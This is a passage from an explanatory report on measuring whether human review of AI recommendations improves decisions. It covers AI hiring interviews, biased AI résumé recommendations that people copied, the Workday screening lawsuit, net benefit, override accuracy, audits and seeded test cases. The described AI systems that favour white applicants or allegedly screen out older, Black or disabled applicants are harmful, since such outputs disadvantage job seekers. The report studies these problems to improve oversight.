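| Interview to offer | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |
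| Application to first day at work | 19 days | 22 days |

The AI reached applicants sooner, but the whole process took longer because recruiters were slower to decide about people whose interviews they had to review afterwards than about people they had interviewed. The three-day difference in the total could be chance, but there is no sign that AI made hiring faster overall. The AI would have looked like a success to a manager who tracked the time to a first interview and a disappointment to one who tracked the time to fill a post, but both would have missed that 17% more applicants were in work a month after starting.

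The additional offers didn't go to weak applicants. Of every 100 offers made after a human interview, 53 led to a person staying at least a month, compared with 56 after an AI interview. That difference may also be chance, but a looser threshold for offers would normally have lowered the figure. The gain came entirely from more people receiving offers and starting work, since 82% of those who started in each group stayed the month.

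Random assignment also provides rare evidence of how many suitable people an employer missed. The two groups of applicants were alike, but for every 1,000 applications, the AI group produced about eight more employees who stayed at least a month. With human interviewers, the company had probably been losing roughly that many people who would have stayed that long. It couldn't have discovered this by studying its existing staff.

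The AI seems to have done better by being more thorough. It covered at least ten of the fourteen possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs and ended many more interviews early. When the AI had asked the questions, recruiters gave less weight to interview performance and more to the language test. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and 7% because of technical problems.

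Cost per interview can mislead in the same way as speed. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. At the top price, an AI interview costs 22% more than a human one, but the cost per person still employed after a month is only about 4% higher, excluding setup costs.

A month is a short time to judge an employee, but the newer version of the study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that hired workers were no less productive, which makes the result more convincing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the experiment covered one provider and one kind of job in one labour market. Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the company after the experiment, said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is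 probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

### Managers who overruled a good test

Human recruiters kept the final say in this experiment, but *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, gives a reason to doubt that this is the safest arrangement. The study followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire against its ratings. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test.

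Managers differed in how often they overruled the test by hiring a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often had hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they noticed something it missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

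So more human discretion isn't always better, and a high number of overrides doesn't prove that an organisation reviews recommendations carefully. Hoffman and colleagues' finding doesn't mean that every override was a mistake, or that firms should forbid overrides. A manager who learns that an applicant invented a previous job should ignore a green rating. The result also depends on the quality of the test, which did predict how long people would stay.

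### People who copied a biased recommendation

A reviewer who defers to the software causes harm when its advice is bad. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how people respond to racially biased recommendations. They recruited online participants in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers made four of the applicants equally qualified, of whom two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and they excluded any decision in which a participant chose him.

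Participants therefore had to pick two white applicants and one from the other group, or the reverse. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations, but they based the moderate bias towards white applicants on how three real language models ranked similar résumés.

| AI recommendation | Share of AI recommendations favouring white applicants | Estimated chance that people chose two white applicants |
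|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Always favours white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

People copied moderate bias in AI hiring recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) quotes Wilson as saying that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious, but participants followed even the most one-sided advice about nine times in ten. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to some extent.

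The 90% figure makes the change in who got an interview sound larger than it was, because nobody could choose more than two white applicants. White applicants made up about half of those chosen without AI advice and 63% of those chosen with the most biased advice, when the maximum was 67%. That difference would still put other applicants at a large disadvantage if an employer repeated it over thousands of vacancies.

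Following the AI wasn't an obvious error in any single decision either, because participants had to choose three of four equally good applicants and the recommendation was as good a way as any. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up many decisions, which an individual reviewer can't do. More time per résumé might therefore help less than it would in a patent office, where a longer search can turn up a decisive document. The experiment didn't test this, because it did not vary the time. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and no real applicant's job depended on their choices.

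### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known legal challenge to automated screening, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He sued in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Mobley says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

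A rejection at that hour suggests nobody read the application. It doesn't show that the decision was wrong or discriminatory, because the employer could have set a simple rule, such as requiring a certain licence. The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. If every post had 60 equally good applicants, nearly one applicant in five would get 100 rejections in a row by chance.

So far, the court has decided only that the case can continue. In 2024, it accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025, it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026, a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The lawsuit now includes claims of disability discrimination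 and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The judge called Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws do not apply "odd" for a company based in California (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. Mobley has not yet proved that he was rejected by Workday's software rather than by the employers' own settings or staff. He also hasn't proved that the software treated people worse because of race, age or disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. A useful study would compare rejection rates for similarly qualified people of different ages, races and disabilities.

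The lawsuit also raises a problem that no single employer would notice. Suppose each of ten employers has a 50% chance of wrongly filtering out a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the person is about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, the chance is one in two. Workday's customers can choose their own criteria, so their decisions are unlikely to be this closely linked, but nobody outside the company knows how closely linked they are.

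### Do employers reward speed?

The evidence that employers reward volume is thinner in hiring than in the other fields. The recruitment company in the Philippines kept entry barriers low so that it could interview as many people as possible, and its offices had monthly hiring targets. But it also judged the quality of its hiring by whether people started work and stayed for a month, so it had a reason to care about more than volume. Wilson and colleagues mention a company that reported saving over £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening, which shows what companies like to advertise but not that anyone's pay or promotion depended on the number of applicants screened.

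There is somewhat more evidence that human review has shrunk. In a 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, 21% of companies said they reject applicants without human review. The survey figure doesn't show how long the other 79% spend on review, so they may include both employers who read every application closely and employers who glance at a ranked list. On Freelancer.com, employers who did not spend more time on each job must have spent less time on each proposal.

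Whether hiring decisions got worse depends on what the software does. The AI interviewer gave recruiters more information about each person, and more of the people they hired stayed in the job. Software that rejects people faster using the same limited applications doesn't add information, and none of these studies measured how many good applicants it rejects.

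## Which measures would capture the quality of decisions?

If the truth about every case were known, employers and other organisations could start by measuring the final decisions made after review, because people benefit or suffer from those decisions, not from the software's recommendations. Finding out the truth is a separate problem.

For the team with 300 hours to review either 1,000 or 5,000 candidates, the results are:

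| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 600 | 850 |
| Wrongful actions | 20 | 2,280 |
| Cases missed | 400 | 150 |
| Precision after review | 97% | 27% |
| Recall after review | 60% | 85% |
| Reviewer time per right action | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |

Precision after review is the share of actions that were right. Recall after review is the share of the 1,000 true cases that led to action. The example assumes that reviewers never reject a true case. In practice they would reject some, and those would also count as missed.

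The loose threshold looks better in the last row. Reviewers' time is expensive and worth tracking, but time per right action ignores wrongful actions, so a team can improve the figure by approving everything. Counting correct rejections as well makes the loose threshold look even better, at 7 minutes per correct decision instead of 18, because its many false positives give reviewers more to reject.

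Wrongful actions also differ in severity. Suppose 2 of the 20 wrongful actions under the strict threshold ruin somebody's life, and each does fifty times as much harm as an ordinary one. Together the 20 then do as much harm as 118 ordinary ones. A system that took 60 ordinary wrongful actions would do about half as much harm but look three times as bad in a simple count.

A right action may come too late to help, and a wrongful one does more harm the longer it lasts. Many families could manage without their benefits for two days if an agency stopped them by mistake, but not for a year. An organisation should therefore record how long each case takes to reach a final decision after it arises, and how long each wrongful action lasts before it is reversed. It should also look at the slowest cases, since a median doesn't show how long they took.

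### How many right actions make up for a wrongful one?

Whether the loose threshold's extra right actions make up for its extra wrongful ones depends on *w*, the harm of a wrongful action divided by the benefit of a right one. The value of each option, measured in right actions, is

value = right actions − *w* × wrongful actions.

The benefit of a right action already includes avoiding the harm of a missed case, so missed cases don't need a separate term. The loose threshold adds about nine wrongful actions for each extra right one, so it is better only if *w* is below about one ninth.

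Few people can say what *w* should be. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which introduced a method that medical researchers now use widely, gets it from an easier question: how likely must it be that a case warrants action before someone would act? Call this *threshold probability* *p*<sub>t</sub>. At exactly that probability, the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm:

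*p*<sub>t</sub> × benefit = (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>) × harm.

So *w* equals *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>). Dividing by the total number of cases, *N*, gives the formula for *net benefit*:

net benefit = right actions/*N* − (wrongful actions/*N*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare *w* to the exchange rate that a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. Their medical example is a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold probability is therefore 10%, which implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unneeded biopsy. That is almost exactly the break-even point between the strict and loose thresholds.

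| Threshold probability | *w* | Value, strict | Value, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 599 | 730 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 598 | 597 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 595 | 280 |
| 50% | 1 | 580 | −1,430 |
| 90% | 9 | 420 | −19,670 |
| 99% | 99 | −1,380 | −224,870 |

Doing nothing has a value of zero, and an option beats it only if its precision after review is higher than the threshold probability. The loose threshold has a precision of 27%, so it is worse than doing nothing for anyone who wants to be more than 27% sure before acting. A threshold probability of 5% may be sensible if the action is a letter asking for a missing document. If the action is an air strike and the commander insists on 99% certainty, even the strict threshold does more harm than good, although 97% of the actions taken under it are right.

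*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which can help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of them, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43. This small difference is worth as much as sparing 13 in every 100 women unneeded advanced surgery without missing any cancers.

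More familiar scores can be misleading. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, surveyed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. In the example, accuracy is 99.6% for the strict threshold, 97.6% for the loose one and 99.0% for doing nothing, since 99% of cases don't warrant action. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures and criticized F1, a popular average of precision and recall, most strongly. F1 doesn't properly account for the consequences of errors, and a model with incorrect probabilities can get a better F1 score than one with correct probabilities.

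Net benefit also depends on what "right" means. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) find that a prediction model can harm patients even if it remains accurate after doctors start using it, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may do badly because of the prediction. A right action therefore has to leave people better off than they would have been without it.

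### What the same hours could have achieved

Reviewers with 5,000 candidates can still match the strict threshold's results by keeping only the top-ranked 1,000. Anyone who claims that a longer list improved decisions should therefore compare the results with what the same reviewers would have achieved by reading only the top of the list.

A fixed number of places also makes software easier to compare. If two systems each fill 1,000 places, the one with more correct candidates must also have fewer false positives, so it is better whatever the exchange rate between the two. Flores and colleagues therefore consider precision among the top candidates a suitable measure when an organisation has a fixed quota. They recommend net benefit when the organisation can decide each case separately and knows its threshold.

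*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines *realized net benefit* as the benefit a system can achieve with limited resources. One example is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to an intensive care unit with only three free beds. The shortage of beds reduces the model's benefit, however good its predictions are. The hospital can recover some of that benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but each false positive then does more harm. A hospital can calculate these effects before it uses the model on patients.

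The team can use the same calculation to decide whether to hire more reviewers. With 1,500 hours instead of 300, it could spend 18 minutes on each of the 5,000 candidates and would take 850 right actions and about 210 wrongful ones. This result would be better than the strict threshold's unless a wrongful action does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

But the extra 1,200 hours also count against the larger team. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting a "test harm" from net benefit, based on how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one true case. The equivalent here is the number of hours an organisation would spend to get one more right action. If that number is ten, the extra hours would have to improve the result by 120 right actions to be worthwhile. With *w* equal to 1, the larger team improves it by only 60, so the hours would be better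 spent elsewhere.

### What does the reviewer add?

An organisation also needs to know whether its reviewers make the software's proposals better or worse. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents before deployment, calls for measuring the success rate of review or stating it as an assumption. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

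The basic test compares the person alone, the AI alone and both together. In the 300-hour example with *w* equal to 1, acting on every candidate unread would be worth 200 under the strict threshold and −3,300 under the loose one. Review adds 380 under the strict threshold, for a total of 580, and 1,870 under the loose one, for a total of −1,430. The reviewers contribute nearly five times as much under the loose threshold because they have far more errors to remove, yet the final result is much worse. Their contribution is therefore a useful measure only alongside the value of the final decisions.

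*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) sets out measures that an organisation can calculate from four records per case: the person's first decision, the AI's advice, the final decision and the correct answer. They include how often people changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the advice, how often they did the reverse, and how often the final decision was wrong even though the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right. To record the first decision, the organisation has to hide the advice until the person has answered, at least in a sample of cases.

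Cohen and colleagues measured how accurately 27 people solved visual puzzles with and without AI help. People got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, so reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

Reviewers can add something the AI lacks. In Cohen and colleagues' test with law-school questions, people who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, while the AI alone got 60%. The other three groups got between 47% and 55.5%, so they would have done better to copy the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that, among teams answering questions with AI help, the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer, and they missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it.

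*Override accuracy* is the share of cases in which people were right to override the AI, out of all the cases in which they overrode it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases. They corrected an error in 9.7% of all cases and introduced one in 20.8%, so their override accuracy was about 32%. They made the right decision in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on what the AI showed them. They would have done better by always following the AI. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

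People who saw the most information, including explanations and separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, did best. They accepted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation. But they also accepted wrong advice more often, 65% of the time versus 56%. The difference between accepting right and wrong advice, which Lee calls the *reliance slope*, barely changed, at 12 or 13 percentage points. People made more right decisions because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes.

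*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. In the used-car experiment, people could have reached 75% just by overriding the AI less, but doing better would have required telling good advice from bad.

Whether an override accuracy is good also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting a false positive prevents a harm of *w*, while rejecting a correct candidate loses a benefit of 1. Rejections therefore do more good than harm if more than 1/(1 + *w*) of them are right. If a wrongful action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, rejections do as much good as harm when only one in ten is right. An override accuracy of 32%, which is poor for used cars, could therefore be very good for air strikes.

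### Why good-looking oversight figures can mislead

Most organisations don't have these measures and rely on what their review software records, such as how often reviewers reject a candidate and how long they take. The table below adds a third team, whose manager wants 38% of candidates rejected. This team reviews the same 1,000 candidates as the careful team but rejects 380 of them at random.

| | Careful, strict threshold | Random, strict threshold | Hurried, loose threshold |
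|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Approval rate | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Minutes per candidate | 18 | 18 | 3.6 |
| False positives caught | 380 | 152 | 1,870 |
| Share of false positives caught | 95% | 38% | 45% |
| Override accuracy | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Right actions | 600 | 372 | 850 |
| Wrongful actions | 20 | 248 | 2,280 |

The random team has the same override rate as the careful one but takes about twelve times as many wrongful actions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, but warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. A reviewer with a quota can meet it by rejecting candidates at random or making trivial changes.

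A high approval rate is hard to interpret. If only 1% of candidates were false positives, perfect reviewers would approve 99% of all candidates. A supplier whose contract rewards approvals could raise the approval rate by proposing only the most obvious cases, but would then miss more true cases.

A very short review time, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial, can rule out serious review, but a longer one doesn't prove it took place. The random team could leave each file open for 18 minutes. Mishra and colleagues made people look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and those people still overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

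A bonus for each error caught would give reviewers a reason to prefer worse software, because worse software makes more errors. The share of errors they catch is a much better measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many they missed.

Even override accuracy is easy to game. The hurried team scores 100% because the measure covers only the candidates it rejected, not the 2,280 false positives it approved. A reviewer who rejected one obviously wrong candidate a year and approved everything else would also score 100%. Reports therefore need to show override accuracy alongside the share of errors caught, because it is hard to do well on both without good judgement.

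These figures also depend on which choice takes less work, as they probably did for patent examiners. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. Both choices then take about the same amount of work, though reviewers can paste in the same sentence every time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that recording reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to make their figures look good. The figures are probably more reliable when an organisation uses them to set workloads and thresholds rather than to rank staff.

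### Harms that people refuse to price

Net benefit requires a single exchange rate, and people may reasonably disagree about it. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, notes that the gain from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually impossible to measure. Decision curve analysis avoids part of this problem because it needs only their ratio. But clinicians in several countries gave Van Calster's group thresholds for ovarian surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unneeded operations for each needed one, while a surgeon with a 40% threshold accepts up to 1.5.

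People often don't need to settle such a disagreement. Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit for a range of threshold probabilities, and if one option is best across the whole range, everybody can support it. In the 300-hour example, the strict threshold is better for everyone who wants to be more than 10% sure before acting, so people who disagree about whether the right figure is 30% or 80% still agree on the choice.

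If the best option changes within the range, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the losses over the plausible thresholds. Each wrongful action counts as a loss of *p*<sub>t</sub>, and each missed case as a loss of 1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>. If people's thresholds in the example were spread evenly from 5% to 40%, like the range for ovarian surgery, the average loss would be about 315 for the strict threshold and 629 for the loose one. But averaging can hide a conflict. People at risk of a false accusation of fraud would probably want the agency to be surer than its managers do, and the managers' view would partly offset theirs in the average.

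Some people object to any exchange rate for the gravest harms. With a fixed *w*, enough right actions can make up for any number of wrongful ones, so an army could justify killing a family by pointing to the targets it had chosen correctly. A single score would also hide the deaths. This is a serious objection to reporting only net benefit, but not to measuring the quality of decisions. An organisation can publish the number of errors of each type and severity, and set limits on the worst ones. It would rule out any option that exceeds a limit, then use net benefit to choose among the rest.

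If an organisation may get at most 1% of its actions gravely wrong, it can harm ten times as many people by acting ten times as often and stay within the limit. It can also meet the limit by adding thousands of easy cases. A limit on the number of grave errors prevents both, because the permitted error rate falls as the number of actions grows.

Limits still involve trade-offs. Often, an organisation can guarantee that it makes no grave errors only by not acting. If it allows five a year instead of none, it has decided that the additional right actions are worth the risk. But publishing the limit lets other people see that decision and challenge it.

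Serious errors may also be too rare for counting them to give much warning. Lee therefore proposes counting near misses, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong and a person stopped the error. If near misses become more common, either the software is proposing more dangerous errors or reviewers are catching a larger share of them. Telling which requires measuring the share that reviewers catch.

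## How can an evaluation find out whether decisions were right?

To calculate any of these measures, an organisation must know which cases warranted action, and its own decisions often stop it from finding out. A court can see whether the people it releases commit new crimes, but not whether the people it detains would have done so. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known outcome (a "label", in machine learning).

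| Decision | Outcome becomes known for | Outcome stays unknown for |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | People the judge releases | People the judge detains |
| Lending | Applicants who get the loan | Applicants the bank refuses |
| Hiring | People the employer hires | People the employer rejects |
| Fraud checks | Claims that staff investigate | Claims that nobody investigates |
| Medical tests | Patients who have the test | Patients who don't |

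Most of these examples come from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever an organisation screens people in or out. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, for decades.

Under the strict threshold in the earlier example, the system proposes 1,000 of 100,000 cases. If staff investigate all 1,000 and find that 600 warranted action, they know the system's precision is 60%. Its recall is 60% if the other 99,000 cases include 400 that warranted action, but only 6% if they include 9,400, and the organisation's records would be the same in either case.

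### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

How often reviewers agree with the AI is not a reliable measure of whether decisions were right. Suppose a reviewer and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. If the reviewer starts copying the AI, they will always agree but be right only 80% of the time, so their agreement no longer provides evidence that a decision is right. A reviewer and an AI can also agree because they both rely on the same faulty record, such as the old database entry for the school in Minab.

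Outcomes are better evidence than agreement, but *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A judge who releases a dangerous man has made a bad decision even if the man happens to stay out of trouble. Luck mostly averages out over many cases, so outcomes are more useful for comparing two ways of working than for grading a single decision.

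### Giving the advice at random

The strongest design is to choose at random which cases come with the AI's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this avoids much of the selective labels problem. They count a release as an error if the person goes on to commit a crime, and a demand for bail as an error if the person would not have committed one if released.

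In the invented figures below, nobody can afford bail, so everyone who has to pay it stays in jail.

| Per 1,000 arrested people | Judge alone | Judge with AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Released, not rearrested | 560 | 530 | −30 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 | +50 |

Because chance formed the two groups, they contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. With the advice, the judge released 30 fewer of them, so the judge must have detained 30 more:

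change in needless detentions = −(change in releases that went well).

Of the 50 extra detentions, 20 prevented a crime and 30 were needless. If both errors count equally, the advice added a net 10 errors per 1,000 people. If a needless detention does less than two-thirds as much harm as a release that leads to a crime, the advice helped. The evaluator can work this out without learning what any particular detained person would have done if released.

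The design can't show how many errors the judge makes in total. Any number from 0 to 300 of the judge's original detentions could have been needless. It also can't give an exact figure for the AI acting alone, because the AI would have released some people whom the judge detained. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for the comparison between the AI and the judge, which are closer together when the two mostly agree.

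The result depends on three assumptions. The cases that get the advice must be chosen at random. The advice must affect the outcome only through the decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant his risk score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. And advice on one case must not change the judge's decisions on others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a new crime or a missed court date. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

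The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the error rate did not change significantly. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the tool was working. The trial was small and could have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, and these are interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people would have had to post bail when they did not need to.

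An evaluator can sometimes avoid selective labels by choosing an outcome that somebody else records for everyone. Hospitals, for example, treat injured children whether or not a welfare agency has investigated the family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which some child-protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score when choosing which families to investigate. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. Workers with access got better at identifying children in danger whatever the child's score, so the improvement did not come from deferring to the algorithm.

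A second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Later reports are a slightly weaker measure than hospital admissions, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might report.

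### Reviewers who change with use

The assumption that advice on one case doesn't affect others is doubtful, because people get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. It separates four effects, which the invented error rates below illustrate.

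| Error rate after six months | Without AI on this case | With AI on this case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has never used the AI | 20% | 15% |
| Reviewer has used it on every case | 23% | 18% |

The *immediate effect* is the change the AI makes to a first-time user's error rate, here a fall of 5 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user, here an error rate 3 points higher for the regular user. Together they give the *global effect*, a fall of 2 points, which is what an organisation gets if it adopts the AI for everything. The *skilling effect* is the difference between a regular user who has lost access to the AI and a colleague who never had it, here an error rate 3 points higher for the regular user.

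A trial that shows the advice on a random half of each reviewer's cases can't separate these effects, because every reviewer gets partly used to the AI. It can also get the global effect wrong. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, reviewers agree with the AI more the more they see of it. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and seeing it on every case eventually makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Following an AI that is usually right raises accuracy in this model, so a long trial would understate the AI's benefit by 5 percentage points. If reviewers learn to ignore the AI because of its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit.

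Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and others stop at different dates. This design can measure all four effects, but it needs many reviewers, and Dane County's trial had one judge. In their simulations of growing deference, the design needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the simpler trial if habit had a strong influence, and about 3,700 if it had a weak one.

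Small organisations could still occasionally test how well regular users work without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After they began using AI routinely, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but an organisation would want to know about a drop that large.

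### Random audits of flagged and unflagged cases

Randomising the advice shows whether it helps. To find out how much the whole process misses, an organisation has to investigate a random sample of the cases the AI did not flag. Pilots like Amsterdam's can't measure this because they reveal the truth mainly about flagged applications.

The difficulty is the number of cases it takes. To estimate a base rate *b* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an audit needs about

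*n* = 1.96² × *b* × (1 − *b*) / *m*²

cases. For a base rate of 1%, that is about 1,500 cases for a margin of half a percentage point, 6,100 for a quarter of a point and 38,000 for a tenth. The first of these would tell the owner of the 100,000 cases only that between 500 and 1,500 of them warrant action, when staff have already found 600.

Auditing flagged and unflagged cases separately works better. A random 200 of the 1,000 flagged cases would give the system's precision to within about 7 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. Missed cases are harder to estimate. A random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged cases would typically contain 4 true cases, which could mean anywhere from about 110 to 1,010 missed cases in total, and so a recall anywhere from 37% to 85%. To estimate the number of missed cases to within a quarter of its true value, the team would have to audit about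 13,000 unflagged cases. At 18 minutes each, that would take 3,900 hours, thirteen times what the reviewers have for their ordinary work.

An audit can be more precise if it samples more heavily where missed cases are likely. In the example, the 4,000 cases just below the threshold contain 250 of the 400 missed ones. If auditors took a fifth of their sample from that group and weighted the results accordingly, 1,000 audits would be about as precise as 1,750 chosen at random. They would still need to take most of the sample from the rest of the list, because an audit limited to cases near the threshold would miss any kind of fraud that the model scores as perfectly safe.

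Auditors should also not know which cases the AI flagged, because they would probably examine those more closely. An audit should cover candidates that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved. Otherwise, a wrongly rejected candidate goes unnoticed, like a case the AI never proposed.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a case with a known answer that an evaluator places among real ones without telling the reviewer. Airport software routinely adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. The hospital that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into its radiologists' normal work used the same method.

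Seeding directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which can't be worked out from ordinary records. In the 300-hour example, twenty seeded false positives would usually be enough to distinguish the careful team, which would catch about 19, from the hurried team, which would catch about 9. Detecting a smaller change takes more seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 95% to 85%, an evaluator would need about 140 seeds before the change and 140 after it.

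Seeding many errors can change the performance it is meant to measure. People find targets more easily when they are more common, so a team that sees a seeded error every hour may do better than it would on real work. Seeded errors also take up review time. An organisation can seed errors less often and collect results over several months, but it will then notice a decline in performance later.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds, for example because an invented claimant has no earlier correspondence. Even realistic seeds test only for errors that somebody has thought of. A seed could have tested the weakness behind the Minab strike by using a building that the database listed as a barracks but a recent photograph showed to be a school, though that test is much easier to think of now. The best seeds are probably real past cases, including past mistakes. Some seeds should be correct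 candidates, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Seeding tests the reviewers and says nothing about how many cases the AI misses, so it complements a random audit without replacing it.

### Lenient judges and second opinions

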